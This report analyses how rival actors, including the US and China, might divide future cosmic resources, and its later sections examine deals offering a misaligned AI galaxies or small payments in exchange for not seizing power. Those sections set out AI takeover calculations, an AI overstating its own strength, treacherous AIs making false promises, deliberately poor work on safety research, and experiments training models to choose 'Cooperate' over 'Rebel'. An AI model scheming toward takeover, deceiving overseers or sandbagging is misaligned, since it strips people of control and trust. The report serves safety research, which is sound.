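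Given this patience, the two sides could divide time instead of space, with the mundane side having everything for the first million years and the exotic side having everything afterwards. Nardo rejects this because the descendants of people on Earth would eventually face eviction or worse, and every sacred site would pass to owners who would use it for something else. Dividing the galaxies avoids this handover, and a linear valuer would give up very little, since a later claim to the Milky Way would add only about a billionth to what it already had.

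All these distances and losses assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) reports a deviation from the constant model of about three standard deviations, based on maps of galaxies and the afterglow of the Big Bang. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. According to Ord, moderately weaker dark energy would change little, and much weaker dark energy would remove the limit on how many galaxies settlers could reach. If dark energy became permanently stronger than the constant model allows, it would eventually tear even galaxies apart, which would give linear valuers more reason to hurry.

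### Preserving Earth and optimising the rest

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum and Owe (2022) propose a similar division but argue for it differently. They imagine a genie that will do anything physically possible with the cosmos but can't do its own moral reasoning, and ask what people should wish for. Their answer is to preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other existing life, and to rearrange everything else to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the border should run, what counts as value outside it and what should happen inside.

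This plan doesn't require anyone to own or exchange anything. Baum and Owe are trying to reconcile the moral intuition that improving things is good with the intuition that replacing humanity, even with something better, would be terrible. They also argue that a plan most people can accept lowers the risk of war over the future of the cosmos. They credit Bostrom with an earlier version from 2014, in which humans keep the Milky Way and nearly all of the reachable universe becomes "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure.

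The preserve also works as insurance. If an AI system told to maximise happiness filled the galaxies with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still be worth something, provided the system respected the border. This matters a great deal to a satiable actor but hardly at all to a linear one.

People inside the border would have to accept that life from Earth could never spread beyond it. Baum and Owe think they would lose little, at least compared with what people do now, since only five probes have been sent on paths out of the solar system. Not everyone would have to agree on one use for the region outside the preserve. One variant divides it into wedges and assigns each to a different set of values.

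### People who care what happens far away

Many people may care what others do with distant galaxies, though the discussion so far has assumed that the satiable side does not. They might not want to own another galaxy but still object strongly to someone filling it with simulated minds, or with misery.

Suppose we change Nardo's model slightly, so that the mundane side gets nothing from owning distant resources and loses k points if the exotic side uses all of them. The near-far division then gives the mundane side 100 − k. An equal split of both regions gives it 50 − k/2, since the exotic side uses only half the distant region and the mundane side leaves its own half alone. The near-far division is better for the mundane side only if k is below 100. Above that, the mundane side would rather give up half the near resources to keep half of the distant galaxies unused.

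Some environmental philosophers hold views that could have this effect. They value natural processes that no technological civilisation has altered, even on lifeless worlds. Baum and Owe are sceptical, and think it clearly good to make dead planets more like Earth. They may be right about the ethics, but someone who disagrees still has no reason to accept the bargain. One of their variants, which might help more, would set aside reserves around planets with native life or other special importance, leaving holes in the settled region like those in Swiss cheese. Reserves could satisfy someone who wants a good sample of untouched nature, but would do little for someone who regards every altered galaxy as a separate loss, because that person's objection grows as fast as the linear side's territory.

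When the worry is about suffering, conditions on use may require less sacrifice than reserves. A total utilitarian who plans to fill a galaxy with happy lives might lose little by promising that nobody there will be miserable. People who score good and bad things separately would value this promise highly, since even a little misery makes an outcome much worse in their view.

The parties would have to settle such conditions before the ships left. Ord calculates that a traveller who sets out now could reach a galaxy and return only if it is within 8.2 billion light-years, half the radius of the reachable region. About 2 billion galaxies are that close. Settlers in the other reachable galaxies, close to nine-tenths of the total, could never send a ship, a weapon or a message back to Earth. This should reassure people who fear powerful neighbours, but not people who object to what the settlers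 might do, because they could never find out what happened.

Nardo proposes "firewalls" that would keep news of the outer shells from people in the inner ones, mainly so that ordinary life near Earth would still feel meaningful. The firewalls might spare later generations some distress, but everyone who negotiates or has to approve the division will know what they are agreeing to.

Caring about distant places also exposes people to blackmail. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares deeply about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals. The owner of a distant galaxy could do the same to anyone who cares about suffering there. Forethought warns that if bad things count for much more than good ones, such threats, if carried out, could cancel most of the value of the future even if they used only a small fraction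 of resources. A satiable actor who is indifferent to distant galaxies is safe from this kind of threat.

Majority rule poses the opposite danger, to the linear side. Most voters might mildly dislike what a minority wants to do with its galaxies and ban it, since they would lose nothing by doing so. In a negotiation, the minority could offer the majority something in return for allowing it.

### Ideals that conflict over the same place

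The most direct criticism of Nardo's essay came from a reader who argued that some people would consider each other's ideal worlds worse than nothing. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment would be torture. The reader didn't believe two such people could compromise, and thought the essay had skipped the real difficulty in dividing the universe.

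Nardo replied that the argument is about the values people actually hold and doesn't depend on all conceivable values being compatible. People who think nature is mostly suffering usually care about suffering wherever and whenever it occurs, so they would care far more about the distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo conceded having no good answer for someone who cares only that there is no suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The reader wasn't persuaded, and pointed out that people do hold both of these opposed views about nature, so any future will badly disappoint somebody.

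The reply does help with Earth, because people who want to prevent suffering on a cosmic scale might leave nature here alone in exchange for a say over billions of galaxies. But total utilitarians want the same galaxies, so the two groups would need to agree on how to use them. A ban on misery might satisfy both, provided the first group doesn't also object to creating happy lives.

Nardo thinks contested holy sites are a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Both groups want the same few hectares and wouldn't trade them for distant galaxies.

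## Rival powers that agree on shares before either has won

A government that has already won a decisive advantage can take the galaxies without bargaining for them. While two governments are still racing, though, either could lose nearly everything, and both may prefer an agreed share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through this case with the United States and China as the rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.)

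### A sure half against an even chance of everything

In the paper's example, two powers each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will win a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1, with each equally likely to win. Both value resources logarithmically, on a base-10 scale, so each tenfold increase is worth one point. One unit scores 0, 100 units score 2 and 10,000 units score 4.

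Racing gives each power an even chance of 4 points or 0, which averages 2. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2 points, so 100 units is each power's certainty equivalent. An equal split would give each 5,000, fifty times as much. Together the powers need only 200 units to match the value of racing, so the other 9,800 are their joint gain from a deal, which they can divide however they agree.

An equal split can suit both powers even when their odds of winning are uneven. If one power wins with probability p, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units and its rival's is 10^(4(1 − p)). A power prefers a sure 5,000 units to racing until its chance of winning reaches about 92%, so both powers prefer an equal split to racing when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance. Outside that range, both still prefer some deal to racing, but the shares must be very uneven. For example, a power with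 a 99% chance of winning wants at least 91% of the total.

### If one of the powers is linear

The paper gives both powers logarithmic utility. The figures below for linear and satiable powers are this report's own, with the same stakes.

A linear power with an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 has an expected payoff of 5,000.5 units, which is also its certainty equivalent. It would therefore narrowly refuse an equal split, which would give it 5,000. Each additional percentage point in its chance of winning raises the share it would demand by about 100 units.

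An uneven split still works, because the logarithmic rival needs only 100 units. About 4,900 units remain once each side has its minimum. If they shared these equally, the linear power would get about 7,450 units in total and its rival about 2,550.

All of this gain comes from the rival's chance of winning. That chance yields about 5,000 units on average, so a linear power would trade up to that many for it, but the rival would accept 100. A rival with a smaller chance of winning has less to trade.

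| Chance that the first power wins | It needs, if logarithmic | It needs, if linear | Its logarithmic rival needs | Joint gain if it is logarithmic | Joint gain if it is linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 2,501 | 1,000 | 8,990 | 6,499 |
| 50% | 100 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 9,800 | 4,899.5 |
| 70% | 631 | 7,000 | 16 | 9,353 | 2,984 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 9,000 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 997 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 | 1.1 | 879 | 99 |

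When a linear power has a 90% chance of winning, the joint gain from agreeing on shares is about 1,000 units, a sixth of what it would be if a logarithmic power had the same chance. The joint gain is largest, at about 6,500 units, when the linear power has a 24% chance of winning.

Whether the rival is logarithmic or fully satiable matters much less, because the linear front-runner's own demand limits the deal. Under the formula Q/(Q+1), a satiable rival with an even chance of winning would settle for 3 units instead of 100, which adds only 97 units to the joint gain.

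These units are all alike. If the linear power took distant galaxies as its share and its rival took nearby resources, both could do even better, as they do in Nardo's model.

### Why the gain shrinks as a winner emerges

Once one side has won, the loser has nothing left to offer in exchange for a share. The paper shows that the expected joint gain from a deal falls as the powers learn more about who will win, whatever the initial odds.

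The proof has two steps. First, if both powers reason well from the same information, their current estimate of the odds already reflects everything they expect to learn, so the average of tomorrow's possible estimates equals today's. In mathematical terms, the estimate is a martingale. Second, the joint gain is a concave function of p, which means that its graph bends downwards everywhere. Whatever the current odds, equally likely shifts of the same size in either direction therefore leave a smaller joint gain on average.

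Suppose a logarithmic leader has a 90% chance of winning, and the next news will move that chance to either 99% or 81%, with equal probability. The joint gain from agreeing today is 6,016 units. After the news, it will be either 879 or 8,256, which averages 4,568.

The leader may still want to wait. If the powers always shared the joint gain equally, the leader would get 6,989 units by settling now, while waiting for the news would be worth as much to it as a sure 7,488. The rival would get 3,011 by settling now, but waiting would be worth only about 1,350 to it. The rival can therefore offer the leader an extra 1,000 units to settle now, which both would prefer to waiting. The paper concludes more generally that the weaker side can always offer the stronger one enough to make an early deal worthwhile.

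A linear leader has much less reason to hurry. With the same odds and the same news, it would get about 9,499 units by settling now and would lose less than one unit on average by waiting. Its logarithmic rival would get 501 units now, and waiting would be worth only 219 units to it. The rival could still give up something to settle sooner, but the leader would hardly care about the date. The leader would lose the full average gain of 499 units only if it let the race run to the end without a deal.

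Early deals may also be fairer, because powers that do not know which of them will lose have a reason to make losing bearable. The paper compares this to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Later, the terms depend more on who is stronger. But a linear power has only a weak motive to make losing bearable, since it would accept a worse outcome if it lost in exchange for a slightly better average outcome.

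*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* favours early deals from an outsider's point of view because they would leave at least two centres of power. People could then compare two systems, and the two sides could later trade over moral aims. The paper considers deals between great powers the most promising kind of early agreement but also the hardest to bring about, partly because no higher authority could enforce them. It also warns that people who commit early may regret it once they understand more.

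The powers could lower that risk by agreeing at first only on resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and negotiating over the rest later. This would suit a satiable power well. But a linear power would be showing restraint now in return for galaxies that the first agreement didn't cover, and it might be the weaker party in the later negotiations.

### Insurance against a small future

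The discussion so far has assumed that the powers know how much there will be to divide, but settling other stars might prove impossible, or governments might forbid it. The paper's second type of deal uses this uncertainty by having a party that cares a lot about the size of a boom insure one that mainly fears missing out on the basics.

In the paper's example, Annie is risk-neutral and Bob values resources logarithmically. Each will have 100 units if the total turns out large and 10 if small, and the two cases are equally likely. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in the large case and she will give him 8 in the small one.

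| | Large total | Small total | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 | 66 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 44 | 35.5 |

Bob gives up a fifth of his average holdings but is still better off, because 8 more units matter a lot to someone who has only 10. Annie ends up with almost nothing in the small case but doesn't mind, because her average holdings rise by a fifth. The large case could be one where governments auction titles to stars or permits to capture part of the Sun's energy.

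The same trade becomes far more lopsided when the possible boom is larger. Suppose, again using this report's figures, that two powers have agreed to split equally a total that is as likely to be 10,000 units as 20. The linear power offers 9 of its own 10 units in the poor case. In exchange, a logarithmic rival would give up as many as 2,368 of its 5,000 units in the rich case. A satiable rival, under the formula used above, would give up all but about 23 of its 5,000.

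Insurance can therefore lead a linear front-runner to accept a deal it would otherwise reject. If that power had a 70% chance of taking everything and would get nothing if it lost, racing would bring it 3,507 units on average, while an equal split would bring it only 2,505. Adding the most favourable insurance deal with a logarithmic rival would raise the second figure to about 3,685, which is more than it would expect from racing.

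A linear power can't buy more than its rival owns, so if the two hold equal shares, trading in this way can at most double what it has in the rich case. The paper makes this point about its third type of deal, in which the parties trade on the answer to a moral or theoretical question. For example, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that value depends on total wellbeing, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each has 50 units, and Ben sells Ava all of his in the unlikely case for 6 of hers in the likely one. The expected value of Ava's holdings rises from 545 to about 1,040, and no deal with Ben alone could raise it much further.

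Private insurance of this kind depends on how governments hand out the new resources. If they hold auctions, people can buy stars with money they already have, so two people can each put money in escrow today and let the winner bid with it. If a government gives every citizen an equal claim, most wealth may consist of claims that nobody owned when the deal was made. The parties would then have to pledge future income, and courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a pledge of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Two governments making such a deal would have no court to enforce it in either case.

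The parties also have to agree before they know whether the boom is coming, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes the house.

### Why states may fit neither curve

These calculations each treat a state as a single actor that cares about how many resources it has. Real governments may care more about their rank. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

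A remark to reporters is poor evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation. But suppose two states did care only about coming first, so that first place was worth one point, a tie half a point each and second place nothing. Their scores would always add up to one, so no division of the galaxies could give both of them more than an even race would. A linear power, by contrast, could take distant galaxies and let a status-seeking rival come first on Earth, as long as the rival didn't count galaxies in the ranking.

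Security concerns could also lead a satiable state to demand far more than its citizens need. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Suppose a satiable power felt safe only with a quarter of the total. In the example above, it would need 2,500 units instead of 3, and a linear rival with a 75% chance of winning would no longer leave it that much. A rival's holdings in very distant galaxies are less threatening, since settlers in most of them could never send a weapon back. The satiable power would still need to limit what its rival kept near Earth.

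Governments are also divided. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China while Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent has played down these differences. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing see divisions in Washington behind the latest chip restrictions and want to preserve their relationship with Trump. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office. Even an accurate curve of one faction's preferences could be a poor guide to the next government's.

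The model also requires the two sides to agree on the odds, and they may not. Bessent says the US is obviously ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the US is ahead, but he told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Two logarithmic powers can reach a deal even if they disagree widely about who would win. If each put its own chance of winning at 92%, an equal split would still satisfy both. A linear power leaves much less room for disagreement. If it put its own chance at 90%, it would leave its rival just under 1,000 units, and a logarithmic rival would accept that only if it put its own chance below 75%.

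### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

China's commerce ministry said American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, which the White House calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its purpose is to exchange "views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but the fact sheet doesn't define an incident.

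Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, but not cooperation on the technology or broad rules for governing it. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, although he said talking could build confidence. In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

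Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

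None of these accounts mentions shares of future resources, on Earth or in space, or a limit on how far ahead either country may get. The White House's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which suggests that Washington has little interest in the institutions a resource-sharing treaty might need.

The US and China bargain over advanced chips, which affect who is likely to win but not what the winner would owe the loser. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some of the most advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with this competition.

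## Offering an AI system part of the cosmos for not seizing power

The United States or China might build a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and both countries could lose control to it. If the system resembles the paperclip-maker described earlier, it values resources linearly, while most people are closer to satiable. People could therefore offer it a large part of the distant universe in return for not trying to seize power.

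### What a linear AI would accept

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered when an AI system would fight people and when it would cooperate. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, since they would help achieve it. Shulman replied that this drive is less dangerous in a system that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, because a lower chance of victory makes fighting less attractive compared with cooperating.

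Suppose a system values a successful takeover at S, a failed one at F and cooperation at C, and its chance of success is p. It will cooperate if C is greater than pS + (1 − p)F. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 60, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. Shulman suggested two precautions in case nobody can build reliably safe AI. Developers could make systems whose wants can be satisfied with few resources, and people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

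An AI that values resources linearly might have a probability p of gaining the whole universe through a takeover attempt, and otherwise get nothing. To cooperate, it would need an offer of at least a share p. If it puts the chance that people keep their promise at q, it would need p/q. An AI with an even chance of success and 90% confidence in the promise would therefore need about 56% of the universe. The required share rises if people would be lenient towards a defeated AI. If they would let it keep a tenth of the universe after a failed takeover, an AI with an even chance of success would need 55% even if it trusted them completely.

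How much of the cosmos people would have to offer depends on the system's own estimate of its chances of seizing power, which they can't observe directly. The system would gain by persuading them that it is stronger than it is.

### Who could afford the price

Most people could give an AI half of the reachable universe and still have nearly everything they want. If a linear AI had a 50% chance of seizing power and trusted people to keep their promise, it would accept about 10 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and leave people the rest. An AI with a 99% chance would still leave people 200 million galaxies.

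People who want little can make up for an AI's distrust by promising it more, as the front-runner's satiable rival can. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of taking over. If people insist on keeping half the universe, the AI will accept only if it is at least 80% confident that they will honor the deal. If they would be content with the Milky Way, they can offer everything else, and the AI needs to be only slightly more than 40% confident.

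Total utilitarians would object to these terms. An AI that has an even chance of success and is 60% confident that people will honor the deal would need at least 83% of the universe, which leaves 17% for people. If a failed takeover does no lasting damage, refusing gives people an even chance of keeping everything. A linear valuer counts that as half the universe. Total utilitarians therefore do better by refusing whenever the AI has any doubt that people will honor the deal, although two linear sides can still gain from a deal if fighting would destroy much of what they want. A satiable person, by contrast, would be exchanging an even chance of losing everything for near-certainty of having enough.

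Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an AI given so much might soon be able to seize the rest. Giving it galaxies too distant to threaten Earth would eventually reduce this danger. But the danger would be greatest before the AI's ships left, because it would have to build the first ones near Earth, and a system with the industry to settle billions of galaxies could probably conquer one planet.

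The AI might also be too impatient to want distant galaxies. Forethought assumes in its examples a system that discounts future payments by 10% a year. To that system, a payment of about $75 billion in 200 years would be worth $394 today, so it would rather have money or computing time soon.

### Why a cheap request still needs leverage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone without any deal because space is so large that it would hardly miss one planet. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors to capture its energy. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so the AI would lose that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could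 easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that alone gives him no reason to do it.

The policy of minimal generosity that Bostrom and colleagues recommend works only if the powerful care at least slightly about others. A misaligned AI may not care at all, and a linear AI would count even the tiny loss that such generosity involves.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy their sunlight. Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that each country keeps its land and workers. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land. A superintelligence could probably use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it wants than people could, so it would do better by taking the sunlight.

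This is a strong argument against relying on an AI that has already won, but it doesn't rule out a deal with one that might still lose. Before a takeover, people can shut the system down, refuse to give it more computers or warn others about it. The Milky Way provides only about a billionth of the starlight within reach, so a linear AI would give it up for help that raised its chance of winning by more than about one part in a billion. Very little leverage is therefore enough to make the offer worthwhile, as long as people still have it when they make the deal.

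People also need some assurance that the AI will keep its side of the bargain later, when it no longer needs them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, points out that an AI gains nothing from being honest unless people can distinguish it from a treacherous one. If people would release either one in return for the same promise, the treacherous AI can make the promise, go free and keep everything. Soares thinks that anyone who could read an AI's intentions well enough to prevent this could probably build an aligned system instead.

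People can avoid relying on an AI's promise by giving it the promised resources only after it has shown restraint, but the AI then has to trust them to deliver.

### Insurance from worlds where people succeed

One proposal is meant to give people leverage over an AI that has already taken over. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggests that if people succeed in building aligned superintelligence, they should use some of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. If it changes its own code so that it will never harm people, and leaves them free on Earth for at least a billion years, it receives ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on.

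An AI that has just taken over in the real world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. A linear AI should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven. It has to make the commitment before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated.

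Matolcsi quotes three objections that Soares raised to an equivalent plan. The first is that people may have almost no chance of building aligned AI, so there would be almost nobody to run the simulations. If success required 75 lucky coin flips in a row, the chance would be about one in 4×10^22. A promise of 10^20 stars would then be worth less than a hundredth of a star to a linear AI. Matolcsi doesn't believe the chance is anywhere near this small.

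Soares also doubted that the survivors could guess what an AI in another world would want. Matolcsi thinks simulations avoid this problem because the AI in the simulation can use the ten planets as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone.

The third objection is that successful people may prefer to spend their planets on something else. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to contribute, and that he would give planets from his own share. He grants that a total utilitarian would find this a bad deal, since it gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another. He would still contribute because he also has an ordinary wish that his friends and their children not be killed. According to Matolcsi, Soares has grudgingly agreed that the plan might work.

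The plan still depends on human leverage, but that of people who have already succeeded elsewhere. It also aims to save only one planet. Many people would be satisfied with that, but a linear valuer would still consider it a near-total loss.

### Whether an AI could trust people to pay

In the more common deal, the AI cooperates now and people pay it later. Forethought describes several ways to make such an offer believable. Individuals could make personal promises, and AI companies could adopt honesty policies or set up teams to pay AI systems. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to meet AI systems' reasonable requests. The strongest measure would be for governments to let AI systems own property and make contracts.

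*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", through which AI systems could hold assets. Courts could dissolve a misaligned A-corp and confiscate its assets. A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop rogue systems. Critics worry that an AI could behave well under this arrangement while gathering resources for a later takeover. The paper replies that a misaligned AI would want resources anyway and, without A-corps, would get them in ways that are harder to see.

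Legal rights would help an AI collect wages, which an AI company can pay out of its revenue. They would not help it collect the Andromeda galaxy, which no company or government owns. Promising the galaxy to an AI would require an agreement among everyone who might later claim it, and their successors would have to keep that agreement.

An AI may have trouble believing even a small offer. People control nearly all the information it sees, and developers and users may make fake offers to test it. Society could also change completely before a distant payment is due. Forethought suggests that companies make public commitments, reserve some channels for genuine offers and put evidence of past payments in records that are hard to fake. Forethought thinks a capable AI would probably recognise the truth if people really did pay. But a record of paying AI systems a few cents a day would be only weak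 evidence that a company would keep a promise to hand over half the universe.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will carry it out, and warns that a better ability to make such commitments also makes extortion easier. For example, an AI that could commit to leaving Earth alone could also commit to carrying out a threat.

### Training AI systems to accept less

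Forethought's main proposal is to train AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so that nobody has to offer them galaxies. A CARA system values w dollars at 1 − e^(−αw), where α determines how quickly its wants are satisfied. In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01. About $69 then gives the system half the value it could get from any amount of money, and $394 gives it 98%. This training would turn a linear valuer into an extremely satiable one.

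If a failed takeover would leave the system with nothing and a successful one would bring it vast wealth, the system will cooperate for any payment above (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)). The $394 figure in the table below is Forethought's, and the other amounts come from the same formula, rounded up to the next dollar.

| Chance of successful takeover (p) | Confidence in payment (q) | Linear AI wants | CARA AI wants |
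|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% of the universe | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% of the universe | $82 |
| 80% | 90% | 89% of the universe | $220 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 95% | 90% | More than everything | No payment is enough |

The $394 is the present value of all future payments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day, or roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charge for the output of their best models. Forethought would pay every running copy of a system separately, in case the copies don't care about each other's income. To allow for mistakes, it would also pay far more than the minimum.

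In the last row of the table, the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to receive what it was promised, so neither kind of system accepts any offer. Risk aversion greatly reduces how much people must offer but doesn't remove the need for leverage. Forethought accepts that its proposal won't restrain an AI that is almost certain of success. It hopes to reach agreements with earlier and weaker systems, which could then help people align stronger ones.

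Logarithmic utility would be a much weaker safeguard than CARA utility because it has no ceiling. Suppose an AI with logarithmic utility has an even chance of succeeding at a takeover, and would end up with 10^30 dollars if it succeeded and $1 if it failed. It would want 10^15 dollars to cooperate, even if it fully trusted people to pay. A CARA system also accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million.

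The training wouldn't have to be precise. With α set at one in a million, a system would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so it would look nearly risk-neutral in small decisions. It would still accept about $3.94 million, a wage of around $1,000 a day, to forgo a takeover on the terms in the fourth row of the table. But a system that was too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

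### Whether such systems would still be useful

A business wouldn't want an AI that refused every worthwhile risk with the company's money. Forethought answers that the system needs to be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge funds already face this problem with human traders, who are cautious about their own wealth, and design bonuses to encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money. A rich AI wouldn't necessarily stop working either, because a flattening utility curve describes which gambles a system prefers, not how much effort it will make for another dollar.

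Payment might also persuade a misaligned AI to do work it would otherwise do badly on purpose. Suppose completing some safety research would reduce its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A linear AI would require almost 2% of the universe to do the research, while the CARA system in the main example would require $1.99.

Some work, notably AI alignment research, is too hard for people to check straight away. People could promise to pay for it once they were able to judge it. If that took five years, a CARA system that was 51% confident of being paid, and expected the work to end any chance of a takeover, would want about $633. People could also check random parts of the work or pay another AI to look for faults.

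Forethought particularly wants to pay systems to reveal that they are misaligned. If people let a system spend a modest sum almost however it liked, its purchases could show what it really wanted. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, 2026) similarly proposes satisfying an AI's unintended wants when this takes few resources, so that it can concentrate on being helpful. Mallen would still prefer developers to avoid creating such wants, and to slow AI development if necessary.

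### Objections to risk-averse AI

Paying an AI gives it money that it could use against people. Forethought compares this to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. They already command the army, so the wine adds little to their power but may make them less inclined to use it. The analogy is persuasive for a payment of 10 cents a day, but much less so for the large payments that a linear AI would demand.

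Extreme caution could itself be dangerous. A CARA system that cares only about human welfare would give so much weight to the worst outcomes that it might try to make humanity extinct to prevent a tiny chance of something even worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare. Payment helps in some cases, because the AI could use it to make a catastrophe less bad, but Forethought admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

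A clever AI might also decide that its preferences are foolish, since it would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe. But Forethought sees no clear reason why it would change them. Many risk-averse agents will accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse if they expect to face it many times, because gains and losses tend to even out. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) won't, because its certainty equivalent for several independent gambles is the sum of its certainty equivalents for each one, so if it would refuse one such gamble, it would also refuse a thousand of them.

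Yudkowsky raises a different concern about stability. An AI content with very little might still build a more ambitious successor, because that could be the easiest way to satisfy its limited goal. Companies might also replace undemanding systems with more driven ones that earn more money.

In an online discussion of Forethought's paper, a critic argued that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously as evidence of danger than complicated laboratory evidence that a company had bought from an AI. A linear AI might attempt a takeover with a small chance of success and thereby warn everyone, whereas a cautious one might take its payments and wait for other AI systems to win. Forethought's side replied that a paid disclosure with compelling evidence could have a similar effect without the damage. That may be true for researchers, but a government seems very unlikely to react as strongly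 to a disclosure as to an attempted takeover.

### Training risk aversion into language models

Developers could train an AI to be risk-averse by offering it choices between real prizes, rewarding the choices that fit the CARA curve and letting it spend its winnings. Forethought also proposes adding payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. Developers would set the payments so that their total value on the CARA curve rose in step with the score. An AI that learned to do the task well would then also learn to value money in the intended way.

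Developers can't train an AI on real choices with cosmic stakes, so any caution it learns with small prizes has to carry over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on imaginary choices with astronomical stakes. A "Cooperate" option offered a better chance of a moderate prize, and a "Rebel" option offered a worse chance of a far larger one.

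Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. Training it on worked examples raised this to around 70%, whether or not the examples included exact ties between options. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers produced a rate of 52%, and adjusting its internal signals while it ran produced a rate of 39%. Two other sizes of Qwen and models from the Gemma and Llama families gave similar results.

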